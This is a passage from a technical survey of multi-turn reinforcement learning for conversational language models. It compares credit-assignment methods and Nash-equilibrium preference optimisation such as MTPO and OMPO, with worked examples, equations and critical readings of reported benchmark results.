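| RLOO, one score for all turns | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| GRPO, one score for all turns | 26.4 | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| PPO with a critic and implicit turn-wise rewards | 27.2 | 45.2 | 62.4 |
| RLOO with implicit turn-wise rewards | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |
| GRPO with implicit turn-wise rewards | 31.1 | 42.8 | 71.7 |

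Of the three methods without implicit rewards, PPO did worst on diagnosis but best on documents. These results are more mixed than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the critic did not help, which they attribute to unpredictable users making values hard to learn. PPO's critic also predicted a value after every token, so this was not a clean test of a critic that predicts values turn by turn.

### One score for every turn

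Multi-turn GRPO is simpler. It subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each complete attempt at a task, divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, and credits every turn in the attempt with the result.

*RTPO* gives a formula for what this credit contains. Let $\mu$ be the average score for the prompt, and let $Q$ and $V$ be expected scores under the current policy. Before division by the standard deviation, the credit for turn $a$ in state $s$ is

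$$u(\tau)-\mu=\underbrace{[u(\tau)-Q(s,a)]}_{\text{later events}}+\underbrace{[Q(s,a)-V(s)]}_{\text{this turn}}+\underbrace{[V(s)-\mu]}_{\text{earlier events}}.$$

Suppose the assistant in the subscription example follows the reference policy, which averages 0.9. It asks its question, the user names the service, and the assistant gives a vague reply, which scores 0. Both turns receive −0.9, for different reasons:

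| Turn | Earlier events | This turn | Later events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Vague reply | 0.1 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.9 |

The question receives most of the penalty for a later mistake. Earlier events add the same amount to the score of every turn the model might take in a given state, so they don't favor any of those turns. The effect that *RTPO* describes as bias therefore mostly disappears from the policy's average update. Random variation in later events also averages to zero once the state and turn are fixed, so the main problem with a shared score is noise, which grows as conversations get longer and users become less predictable.

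Even so, the method can work well. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, trained customer-service agents with a simulated user and checked only whether the final state of the database or other environment was correct. On nine sets of tasks from the τ-bench family of benchmarks, multi-turn GRPO raised the average share of tasks completed from 22.7% after fine-tuning to 34.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 25.4% to 42.5% for a 14-billion-parameter one. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar method for a Minecraft agent, with a reward for success and a small penalty for each token.

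GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. In the runs of Zhao and colleagues, this happened in 39% of groups for the smaller model and 31% for the larger. They added credit based on the user's next reaction. A user reply that supplies requested information or confirms a step scores 1, a challenge or a request for clarification scores −1, and a vague reply scores 0. The learner compares these scores across attempts at the same point in the conversation, halves the result and adds it to the outcome credit. For example, an assistant that asks which service to cancel would get credit as soon as the user named it.

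This raised the averages by a further 5.9 points for the smaller model and 10.2 for the larger. The figures average three training runs per model size, and the method scored higher in every matched pair of runs. Both the timing and the content of the reactions mattered. In a single-run test, the smaller model scored 39.4% with correctly matched reactions, 34.7% without reactions, 33.9% with reactions shifted by one turn and 32.7% with random ones.

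However, about 97% of the larger model's total gain came from the two telecom sets, in which users carry out instructions on their own devices and report what happened, so their replies directly show whether the previous instruction worked. Elsewhere the effects were small or mixed, and two of the three retail scores fell. The simulated user also labelled its own reactions, whereas a deployed system would have to infer the labels from what real users write.

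### Implicit turn-wise rewards

Wang and colleagues divide the final score among the turns with a second language model, $\pi_\phi$. It starts as a copy of the policy and learns to predict outcomes from the sum of its log-ratios. For outcomes $R$ between 0 and 1, training matches $\sigma(\beta\rho_{\pi_\phi}(\tau))$ to $R$, where $\rho_{\pi_\phi}(\tau)$ is the sum over all the model's turns. The part of this sum that belongs to turn $h$ becomes its reward:

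$$r_h=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_h|s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h|s_h)}.$$

Individual turns have no labels. The model learns which turns tend to appear in successful conversations and uses this to divide credit for the outcome among them. Like M-KTO, the formula leaves out the value of the prompt and the randomness in the user's replies, so the division is only approximate when users are unpredictable.

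The scale of these rewards also drifts during training. In the normalised version, which produced the results in the table above, each turn instead receives a share of the actual outcome. The shares add up to one and are proportional to $e^{r_h/c}$, where $c$ is an adjustable constant. A small $c$ gives nearly all of the outcome to one turn, and a large $c$ divides it equally.

The normalised rewards improved results for all nine combinations of task and method, but by very different amounts. With RLOO, maths accuracy rose from 29.1% to 32.5%. Wang and colleagues report a 34.4% improvement here, but their score also deducts about five points per thousand tokens, so it rose partly because the new model wrote less than half as much. As a control, they divided the outcome among the turns at random. This reached 30.0% on maths, 37.8 on documents and 63.2 on diagnosis, close to the results from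 giving all turns one score, so the gains appear to depend on which turns get the credit.

The division also agrees fairly well with human judgement. Three experts picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations, and the normalised rewards matched 48 of the 64 choices. Random guessing would match about 16, and Gemini 3 Pro matched 58. Rewards for single tokens were much less stable during training than their sums over turns, which suggests that a turn is a better unit for assigning credit than a token.

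### Optimising the last turn first

A question may look bad only because the assistant handles the answer badly. Reverse-turn policy optimisation, the method in *RTPO*, addresses this by training the last turn before the earlier ones, in the same order as backward induction:

1. The model completes one interaction, and the system saves the state before each turn.
2. The learner resets to the last turn, samples several alternatives and scores them.
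3. It raises the probability of alternatives that beat the group's average and lowers that of the others.
4. It moves back one turn and repeats the process, using the updated model to finish each interaction.

In the subscription example, suppose each turn receives the same Gibbs update as in REFUEL, with $\eta=1$, but the follow-up is trained first. This raises the question's Q-value from 0.8 to 1.409 before the probability of asking is updated. The first pass then raises that probability from 50% to 60.1%, while REFUEL's first round lowers it to 45.0%.

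Each pass takes a lot of compute because of the extra endings. With seven alternatives at each of five turns, the model generates 110 turns, including the original interaction, compared with 40 for GRPO with eight separate five-turn conversations. The convergence proof also assumes a separate policy for each turn, but a language model uses the same weights for every turn, so an update to the first turn can change the later ones.

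The researchers tested the method on tool use with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, without simulated users. It averaged 61.7 across eight mathematics and question-answering benchmarks, compared with 57.7 for SeeUPO, another turn-level method, and 53.7 for GRPO. The gain over GRPO is 8.0 points, or 15%. The paper's figure of 21.5% is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over the untrained model.

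Better credit assignment may explain only a small part of this advantage. In the main comparison, the other methods generated replies from shortened histories but computed their updates as if the model had seen the full ones. The new method used the same history for both. When every method received full histories, the new method averaged 79.1 on four mathematics benchmarks, against 78.2 for the best rival, ARPO. Two of those benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and the new method solved two more than ARPO on one and two fewer on the other.

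### Rewriting the turns that disappoint users

Expectation-confirmation preference optimisation (ECPO) learns from comparisons between single turns. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent*, for assistants that recommend books, games and local businesses. A simulated user with a particular item in mind rates each reply out of five for flexibility, coherence and guidance, and explains the rating. Another language model uses the explanation to rewrite low-rated replies with as few changes as possible. DPO then trains the assistant to prefer the rewritten reply to the original in the same state.

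ECPO needs much less simulation than methods that finish the conversation from several alternatives at every turn. It used 500 conversations, while two such methods used 2,500 and made the assistant worse. Feng and colleagues attribute the decline to noise in the simulated conversations, which could also affect other methods that infer preferences from a few random endings.

ECPO's labels do not measure a turn's effect on the final outcome, though, because the simulated user rates each reply before the rest of the conversation has happened. The results are consistent with this limitation. The fine-tuned assistant's win rate on conversational quality against an agent built on GPT-4o mini rose from 48% to 57% for books, from 42% to 56% for games and from 47% to 63% for businesses. The share of conversations in which it recommended the right item hardly changed, rising from 54% to 56% for books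 and from 44% to 45% for businesses, and staying at 41% for games. Each test had 100 tasks, so these changes in success rate are well within sampling error.

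## The best policy when preferences need not fit a utility

REFUEL, critics and multi-turn GRPO all need a numerical score for each finished conversation. A learner can get these scores from comparisons only if the comparisons fit some utility, and some patterns of preference don't fit any. The alternative is to work with the preferences directly and look for a policy that no other policy beats.

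### Preferences that form a circle

Suppose an assistant can conduct a conversation in one of three styles: answering directly, asking questions first, or explaining everything thoroughly. The raters fall into three groups, each with a consistent ranking of the styles.

| Group | Share of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | Direct, questioning, thorough |
| B | 33% | Questioning, thorough, direct |
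| C | 33% | Thorough, direct, questioning |

Direct conversations beat questioning ones in 67% of comparisons, questioning ones beat thorough ones in 67%, and thorough ones beat direct ones in 66%. No utility can fit these majorities, because it would have to rank direct above questioning, questioning above thorough, and thorough above direct. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives direct, questioning and thorough conversations utilities of 0.013, 0 and −0.013, so it predicts win rates close to 50% for every pair.

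*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar population to show that preferences can be cyclic on average even if no individual's are. Psychologists have long disputed whether individuals have cyclic preferences. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found cycles in human preference data. Bradley–Terry can also fail without a cycle. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 69% of the time, but raters might prefer A only 60% of the time.

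When the model doesn't fit, the learned utility depends on which comparisons are in the data. Direct conversations get the highest utility if most comparisons are between direct and questioning ones, and questioning conversations get the highest if most are between questioning and thorough ones. A *preference model* avoids this problem. It takes two conversations as input and predicts which one raters will prefer, so it can represent a cycle.

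### The Nash policy

As before, $\mathcal{P}(\tau\succ\tau')$ is the probability that a rater prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$. To compare two policies, let each hold its own conversation and average over the results:

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi,\;\tau'\sim\pi'}\big[\mathcal{P}(\tau\succ\tau')\big].$$

The two policies never talk to each other. Each talks to its own copy of the user, and only the finished conversations meet. A *Nash policy* solves

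$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi').$$

In this game, two players each pick a policy, and their win rates sum to one. A Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against every opponent.

For the three styles, the Nash policy mixes 34% direct, 32% questioning and 34% thorough. It wins exactly half of its comparisons against each style. Maximising the fitted utility without a KL penalty gives a policy that is always direct, which loses to thorough conversations 66% of the time. If one percentage point of raters moves from group A to group B, the utility-maximising policy switches from always direct to always questioning, while no probability in the Nash policy changes by more than two percentage points. Munos and colleagues use a similar jump to argue that the Nash policy represents a divided population better.

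The contrast is smaller in practice because developers use a KL penalty. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta=0.1$, the Gibbs policy for the fitted utilities is 38% direct, 33% questioning and 29% thorough, which is also close to an even mixture.

### Why the penalised game has one solution

Without a penalty there can be many Nash policies. If two replies are equally good in every comparison, any division of probability between them works. Lang and colleagues therefore add the usual penalty for both players:

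$$\mathcal{P}_\beta(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

As before, each KL term adds up the expected penalties at every turn.

For single replies, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the penalty makes the payoff strictly concave in one policy and strictly convex in the other, so the equilibrium is unique. If two different policies were both best responses to the same opponent, a policy that averaged their probabilities would have the average of their win rates but less than the average of their penalties, so it would do better than either. There is therefore only one best response to each opponent. In a constant-sum game, any two equilibrium policies for one player are best responses to the same opponent, so they are identical. The equilibrium is also symmetric.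 Swapping the players leaves the game unchanged, so the second player's equilibrium policy is also an equilibrium policy for the first player, who has only one.

With several turns, averaging the probabilities in each state does not average the outcomes, because the policies may reach that state at different rates. Lang and colleagues solve this by weighting each policy's turn probabilities by how often that policy reaches the state. The combined policy then produces the same conversations as tossing a coin at the start and following one of the two policies throughout. Since the state contains the whole history, the argument for single replies now carries over to distributions of trajectories. (Lang and colleagues use the construction to prove that an equilibrium exists. They get uniqueness from the convergence of their algorithm, since one sequence of policies cannot have two limits.)

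The solution $\pi^*$ satisfies $\mathcal{P}_\beta(\pi^*\succ\pi')\ge\tfrac12$ for every $\pi'$. Setting $\pi'=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reference policy, gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\le 1/(2\beta)$, because the probability of winning a comparison is at most 1.

### The value of a turn without a utility

To improve a policy one turn at a time, the learner needs a Q-value. A conversation has no score of its own here, so the Q-value has to refer to an opponent $\pi'$:

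$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s_h,a_h)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\mathcal{P}(\tau\succ\pi')-\beta\sum_{k=h+1}^{H}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})[s_k]\;\Big|\;s_h,a_h\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(\tau\succ\pi')$ is the probability that the finished conversation beats one produced by $\pi'$. (The definition in the paper also subtracts the penalty in the current state. This is the same for every turn available there, so it doesn't affect the choice.)

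The policy $\pi$ continues from the current state, but the opponent starts from the beginning of the conversation, so its conversations may never pass through that state. If the opponent used the same policy and also started from the current state, the policy would win half the comparisons in every state, and every state would have a value of 0.5, apart from penalties. Learning would then not favor turns that lead to promising states over turns that lead to hopeless ones.

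In the subscription example, suppose both players follow the reference policy and raters follow Bradley–Terry. Without penalties, the state where the user has named the service is worth 0.519, and the state where the user has left is worth 0.308. Asking the question has a Q-value of $0.8\times0.519+0.2\times0.308=0.477$, compared with 0.523 for giving general instructions. Asking therefore looks worse than giving general instructions, as it did with expected utilities.

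Lang and colleagues prove that the difference between two policies' payoffs against a common opponent equals the sum, over the states one of the policies visits, of differences in these Q-values and penalties. The learner can therefore improve its overall win rate by solving a separate small problem in each state.

### Multi-turn preference optimisation

Their algorithm, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), uses *self-play*, which means that the current policy is its own opponent. In every state, the next policy maximises

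$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(s,a)\big]-\beta\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-(1-\beta\eta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t).$$

The first penalty keeps the policy near the fixed reference, and the second limits the size of each step. Their weights add up to one, so together they act like a single penalty towards a geometric average of the two policies. The solution is then a Gibbs policy with that average as its reference:

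$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)^{\beta\eta}\;\pi_t(a|s)^{1-\beta\eta}\;e^{\eta Q^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(s,a)}.$$

If the policy has stopped changing, $\pi_{t+1}$ and $\pi_t$ are both $\pi^*$. Dividing both sides by $\pi^*(a|s)^{1-\beta\eta}$ and taking the root of order $\beta\eta$ leaves

$$\pi^*(a|s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{Q^{\pi^*,\pi^*}(s,a)/\beta}.$$

This has the same form as the best policy for a known utility, but it can't be solved by backward induction. The Q-value depends on $\pi^*$ as the opponent, so the score for the last turn is unknown until the whole policy is known, and the learner has to iterate.

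For the subscription example with $\beta=0.1$ and the step sizes from the convergence theorem, the first updates are:

| Policy | Probability of asking | Probability of exact steps after an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| After one update | 42.4% | 94.3% |
| After two | 56.1% | 97.2% |
| After three | 61.7% | 97.8% |
| After four | 64.5% | 98.0% |
| Regularised Nash policy | 69.8% | 98.3% |

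As with REFUEL, the first update lowers the probability of asking, and later updates reverse this. The final probability, 69.8%, is well below the 99.6% that maximises expected utility at the same $\beta$. Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the gap between the two Q-values is only 0.084, compared with 0.545 for utilities. The same $\beta$ therefore constrains the policy more strongly in the preference game.

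MTPO extends Nash-MD, an earlier method for single replies from Munos and colleagues. Nash-MD compares the current policy with a geometric mixture of that policy and the reference, and starts each update from that mixture. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the practical version as having an opponent that can be adjusted between the policy itself and the reference. The multi-turn counterpart, MTPO-τ, uses the mixture both to continue the conversation and as the opponent. It converges to the same Nash policy as MTPO but requires a second policy, and computing the exact mixture over complete replies is infeasible. Munos and colleagues approximate it by averaging the two models' scores for each next token.

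### What the convergence bound covers

With step size $\eta_t=2/(\beta(t+2))$, Lang and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)\le\frac{32\,H\,Q_{\max}^2}{\beta^2(t+1)},$$

where $Q_{\max}$ bounds the size of the Q-values. The proof has three steps:

1. In each state, a standard inequality for mirror descent bounds the new policy's distance from $\pi^*$. The bound is $1-\beta\eta_t$ times the old distance, plus an error of order $\eta_t^2Q_{\max}^2$, plus a term for how much better the current policy's choices are than those of $\pi^*$.
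2. Averaging over the states that $\pi^*$ visits turns the last terms into $\eta_t$ times $\mathcal{P}_\beta(\pi_t\succ\pi_t)-\mathcal{P}_\beta(\pi^*\succ\pi_t)$. The first payoff is exactly one half and the second is at least one half, so the difference cannot be positive.
3. What remains is $\mathrm{KL}_{t+1}\le(1-\beta\eta_t)\,\mathrm{KL}_t+8\eta_t^2HQ_{\max}^2$, and applying this repeatedly gives the bound.

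The convergence guarantee applies to the latest policy. Many older methods for solving games guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, so a developer would have to store many copies of a large model.

The theorem applies to the *tabular* setting, where the learner stores a separate probability for every turn in every state. It also assumes exact Q-values, so the learner must already know the preference function and how users respond, and has nothing to explore. The theorem bounds the number of policy updates, but not the number of conversations or comparisons.

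The bound is loose even as a count of updates. Lang and colleagues show that $Q_{\max}$ is at most the larger of 1 and $4\beta H\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability of any turn under the reference policy. For the subscription example at $\beta=0.1$, the bound is $6{,}400/(t+1)$. The initial distance is at most $1/(2\beta)=5$, so the bound is informative only after about 1,280 updates. For ten turns of 1,024 tokens with Llama 3's vocabulary, $\log(1/p_{\min})$ is at least 12,000 and the bound is more than $7\times10^{13}/(t+1)$.

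The version for language models departs from the theory in several ways. It trains a preference model on existing comparisons and then keeps it fixed, so later iterations add no new information about what raters want. In each iteration, the current policy produces two new conversations from the same prompt, the preference model compares them, and a critic estimates the value of each state. Lang and colleagues also leave out the penalty that limits each step, arguing that the penalty towards the reference already keeps training stable.

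### Winning comparisons and maximising expected utility

Suppose a utility exists, raters follow Bradley–Terry exactly, and the model can choose freely among single replies. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves that the policy with the highest utility then also has the highest win rate against any mix of opponents. With no penalty, it therefore makes no difference whether the learner maximises utility or win rate.

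This link does not hold when the user responds at random, because the model's actions no longer determine the outcome. In the answer-or-ask example, both turns have an expected utility of 1, but asking wins only 44% of comparisons.

Asking wins 44% of the time against an opponent that answers and 50% against one that asks. Answering wins 50% and 56%, respectively. The gap in Q-values is therefore −0.06 whatever the opponent does, so the regularised Nash policy can be computed in one step. The reference policy asks 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25. At $\beta=0.1$ the new odds are $0.25\,e^{-0.6}=0.137$, so the Nash policy asks 12% of the time. The policy that maximises expected utility under the penalty still asks 20% of the time.

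Changing the outcomes makes the disagreement much larger:

| Outcomes of asking | Expected utility | Win rate against answering | Asks under expected utility | Asks under Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with probability 0.25, otherwise 0 | 1 | 44.0% | 20% | 12.0% |
| 8 with probability 0.25, otherwise 0 | 2 | 45.1% | 99.98% | 13.3% |
| 2 with probability 0.75, otherwise −10 | −1 | 54.8% | under 0.001% | 28.8% |

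In the last row, the Nash policy asks more often than the reference, even though a quarter of the questions end very badly. M-DPO also shifts towards asking, which is an error in a method meant to maximise utility, whereas the Nash policy's shift follows from its objective.

The table seems to favour expected utility, and it should for outcomes with a natural scale, such as money, hours or injuries. A developer who can measure such outcomes has little reason to train on win rates. But when utility is inferred from comparisons, its scale comes from how consistently raters choose. If 99% of raters prefer a reply without a spelling mistake, Bradley–Terry gives the correction a utility of 4.6. If only 75% can tell that one medical answer is safer than another, the safer answer gains 1.1. Averaging such utilities can therefore give a lot of weight to trivial points on which everyone agrees. Win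 rates do not give extra weight to serious harm either, but they do not depend on treating raters' consistency as a measure of utility.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) limits how much average utility the Nash policy can lose when users have different utilities and follow Bradley–Terry. For single replies with utilities between 0 and $B$, the best policy within the same KL distance of the reference has at most

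$$\frac{B}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-B}}{1-e^{-B}}$$

times the Nash policy's average utility. The factor is 1.08 for $B=1$, 2.07 for $B=4$ and 5.0 for $B=10$. The loss is therefore small when no outcome is much better than another, and can be severe when a few outcomes matter far more than the rest.

A Nash policy that mixes styles also has a practical drawback, since a user who wants direct answers still gets a thorough or questioning conversation most of the time. Mixing is a reasonable compromise when the assistant cannot tell users apart, but after a turn or two it often can, and then it would do better to adapt. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* instead proposes a sequential game in which one policy commits to a reply and a second responds to it.

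### A teacher and a car dealer

Lang and colleagues tested MTPO on two tasks in which language models play all the parts. In Education Dialogue, a teacher must explain a topic like photosynthesis or the French Revolution to a student who prefers a particular way of learning, such as hands-on activities. The teacher does not know the preference in advance. Gemini Ultra wrote example conversations, and the researchers fine-tuned small T5 models on them to play the teacher and the student. Gemini Ultra also compared pairs of finished conversations by criteria such as clarity and encouragement of questions. The researchers used these comparisons to train the preference model and a Bradley–Terry reward model.

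The main baseline was multi-turn RLHF, which runs the same algorithm with the learned utility in place of the win rate. The single-turn methods learned from two candidate replies in the same state. Gemini judged which reply would lead to a better conversation in one version, and judged after both conversations had finished in the other. The next table gives the percentage of comparisons each multi-turn method won, according to a three-billion-parameter Flan-T5 judge.

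| Opponent | Multi-turn RLHF | MTPO | MTPO-τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 78.8 | 90.9 | 90.7 |
| Single-turn RLHF, replies judged at once | 60.1 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Single-turn RLHF, replies judged after the ending | 59.2 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Single-turn Nash-MD, replies judged at once | 67.2 | 71.9 | 75.8 |
| Single-turn Nash-MD, replies judged after the ending | 55.0 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| Multi-turn RLHF | – | 56.7 | 58.8 |

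Each figure averages nine pairings of three training runs per method, with 1,600 conversations. MTPO's 56.7% against multi-turn RLHF has a standard deviation of 5.3 points across pairings, so its lead over that method is much less certain than its lead over the supervised model. MTPO-τ beat MTPO 56.1% of the time. Lang and colleagues suggest that the mixture keeps the two compared conversations from becoming too similar. But they tuned the mixing weight as well as $\beta$ for this version, so they had more settings to choose from.

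Seeking a Nash policy did not help by itself. With single-turn labels judged at once, Nash-MD won only 37.2% of comparisons with RLHF. Lang and colleagues attribute this to an inaccurate preference model, which moved Nash-MD further from the reference policy than the reward model moved RLHF.

With Gemini Ultra as the judge, the gaps were larger. With 770-million-parameter teachers, MTPO-τ beat multi-turn RLHF 71.2% of the time and single-turn RLHF 72.3%. With three-billion-parameter teachers, it beat multi-turn RLHF 86.1% of the time. The table for the larger teachers gives MTPO-τ a 0.951 probability of beating single-turn RLHF and a 0.069 probability of losing to it. These should add up to one, so the table contains an error, and the true win rate is probably either 95.1% or 93.1%.

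Lang and colleagues expected MTPO to do better here because the task has no underlying reward. But they did not check whether Gemini's preferences contain cycles, so the result doesn't show that cycles caused the gap. The second task, Car Dealer, suggests another explanation. In it, a model sells a car to a simulated customer, and the reward is the sale price. The researchers generated preferences from prices with the Bradley–Terry model, so a utility fits them by construction.

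| Source of feedback | Method | Sale price, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| True price | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58.4 ± 0.3 |
| True preference probabilities | MTPO | 57.1 ± 0.2 |
| Reward model learned from preferences | Multi-turn RLHF | 53.2 ± 0.3 |
| Preference model learned from preferences | MTPO | 58.6 ± 0.3 |

MTPO beat RLHF by 5.4 points where Bradley–Terry holds exactly. Lang and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalise better than a reward model, perhaps because it does not depend on which policy produced the data. If so, this could also explain some of the advantage in Education Dialogue. It remains unexplained why MTPO got higher prices with a learned preference model than with the true probabilities that model was trained to predict.

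Neither task involved people as users or judges. The T5 models were small even by 2024 standards, and Lang and colleagues call the work a proof of concept.

### A preference at every turn

Wu, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, let raters compare the two conversations after every turn, and each player tries to win as many of these comparisons as possible. The players still hold separate conversations. The expected payoff is a sum over turns:

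$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\pi'}\big[\mathcal{P}\big((s_h,a_h)\succ(s'_h,a'_h)\big)\big].$$

This game has no KL penalty, which makes it harder to solve by self-play. In the example with three conversation styles, if the current policy is direct too often, the update moves it towards thorough conversations, then questioning ones, then back to direct. The policies circle the Nash mixture, and only their average approaches it. The latest MTPO policy converges because a KL penalty pulls it inwards at every step.

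Their method, optimistic multi-step preference optimisation (OMPO), anticipates the opponent's next move. It assumes that payoffs will change by as much in the next round as they did in the last. With a single turn, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s)\propto\pi_t(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\eta\big[2\mathcal{P}(a\succ\pi_t)-\mathcal{P}(a\succ\pi_{t-1})\big]\Big).$$

When an interaction has several turns, OMPO applies the same correction to the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of states and turns that a policy produces. Expected payoffs are linear in each player's occupancy measure, so the theory of matrix games applies.

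A policy is an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash policy if no opponent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by exploiting it. Wu and colleagues prove that OMPO finds one within

$$\frac{10\,H\log(1/d_{\min})}{\eta\,\varepsilon}$$

updates, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest occupancy under the reference policy. MPO, the version without the correction, needs up to $16H^4\log(1/p_{\min})/\varepsilon^2$. Halving $\varepsilon$ thus doubles the updates for OMPO and quadruples them for MPO. Both guarantees are for a policy that averages the occupancies of all rounds, not for the latest one.

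The dependence on length improves less than the powers of $H$ alone imply, because $\log(1/d_{\min})$ also grows with $H$. A state is a whole history, so $d_{\min}$ is a product of the probabilities of every turn and user reply in it. For five turns of 1,024 tokens and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the formula gives more than 400 million updates. In ten small random grid worlds, where Wu and colleagues could compute everything exactly, OMPO was hard to exploit after 100 updates, while MPO took 2,000.

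The version used in the chat experiment is much simpler than the theory. The policy writes five candidate replies for a turn, and a preference model compares them in their shared state. The method uses this immediate preference as the Q-value and ignores all later turns, so it is close to single-turn training on the model's own histories. The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for up to three rounds and used GPT-4o mini to score its replies from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench-101, a set of multi-turn dialogues. The untrained model scored 6.22.

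| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on whole conversations | 6.36 | 6.33 | 5.39 |
| SPPO, self-play on whole conversations | 6.48 | 6.54 | 6.58 |
| Step-DPO, candidates in a shared state | 6.43 | 6.55 | 6.44 |
| MPO | 6.63 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| OMPO | same as MPO | 6.74 | 6.78 |

Optimism added at most 0.05 points, so nearly all the improvement came from the version without it. MPO did worse when it used preferences between finished conversations, scoring 6.46 after one round compared with 6.63 for immediate preferences. Wu and colleagues explain that successive questions in these dialogues are often unrelated, so later turns add only noise to the judgement of an earlier one.

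The mathematics experiments used a general preference model to compare solutions, without using the correct answers. OMPO raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2 model from 85.6% to 87.8% on GSM8K and from 55.4% to 57.9% on MATH. MPO reached 87.3% on GSM8K and matched OMPO on MATH. A version of Step-DPO that used GPT-4 to locate the first wrong step scored 86.8% on GSM8K and 58.4% on MATH. The difference between OMPO and MPO on GSM8K is six problems out of 1,319. After one round, judging the finished solution instead of each step changed MPO's MATH score by 0.1 points and left its GSM8K score the same.

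## When whole-conversation training beats single-turn training

In the chat experiment by Wu and colleagues, preferences about the current reply worked better than preferences between finished conversations, whereas REFUEL and MTPO both beat single-turn methods in their own tests. The results may differ partly because "single-turn training" covers methods with different faults. They also differ because whole-conversation training usually needs a model to simulate the user, and a poor simulation can do more harm than judging only the current reply.

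### Three faults with different remedies

Single-turn training on a dialogue dataset treats the earlier messages as a fixed prompt. Gao and colleagues point out that this causes *covariate shift*, because the model learns to respond to histories that another policy generated, but in use it has to respond to its own.

Suppose the logs for the subscription example come from an assistant that asks its question 5% of the time, and users name the service in 4% of the logged conversations. An assistant that asks half the time reaches that state in 40% of its conversations, so the state is ten times as common there as in the logs. This mismatch matters for language models because they learn from limited data and use the same weights in every state. It would do no harm with unlimited data and a separate choice for every state, because the best reply in a state doesn't depend on how often the state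 occurs.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, argue that the resulting error grows with the square of the number of turns. Let $\Delta_h$ be the sum of the absolute differences between the new and old policies' probabilities at turn $h$, averaged over the states that the old policy reaches. If each turn earns a reward of size at most $R$ and $J$ is the expected total, they prove that

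$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{old}})|\le R\sum_{h=1}^{H}(H-h+1)\,\Delta_h.$$

The factor $H-h+1$ counts the rewards that a change at turn $h$ can affect. With five turns and $\Delta_h=0.1$ throughout, the bound is $1.5R$.

The theorem is correct, but it supports the paper's argument less than the paper suggests. It limits the difference between the two policies' results in either direction, so the bound is just as large when the new policy is much better. The quadratic growth also requires a separate reward for every turn. If a conversation gets one score at the end, as in the paper's experiments, the bound falls to $R\sum_h\Delta_h$, or $0.5R$ in the example.

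Online training removes covariate shift only if the current policy generates the conversation histories as well as the replies. A method that samples new replies to histories from old logs still has covariate shift, even though the replies come from the current policy.

Training on new histories does not correct for a rater who ignores later turns. If the subscription assistant trains on its own conversations at $\beta=1$ but the rater counts only immediate help, it still asks its question only 26.9% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the best policy.

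Methods that treat a whole transcript as one reply train the model to predict messages from users and tools. Critics also attribute this fault to single-turn training, but ordinary single-turn training keeps the history in the prompt and computes the loss only on the reply. Whole-conversation methods avoid the fault by masking user and tool messages out of the loss, and this masking accounted for the gap between M-DPO and its unmasked version.

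### When single-turn training loses nothing

Suppose the assistant's turns have no effect on what the user says next, and each turn earns its own reward $r_h(m_h,a_h)$, where $m_h$ stands for the user's messages so far. The utility is the sum of these rewards. In backward induction, the Q-value of a turn is then

$$Q_h(s,a)=r_h(m_h,a)+C_h(s),$$

where $C_h(s)$ collects the rewards already earned and the expected value of later turns. It is the same for every turn available in the state, so it cancels from the Gibbs policy. Optimising each reply separately therefore gives exactly the best multi-turn policy. An assistant that answers a series of unrelated questions comes close to this case, which may be why later turns only added noise in the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

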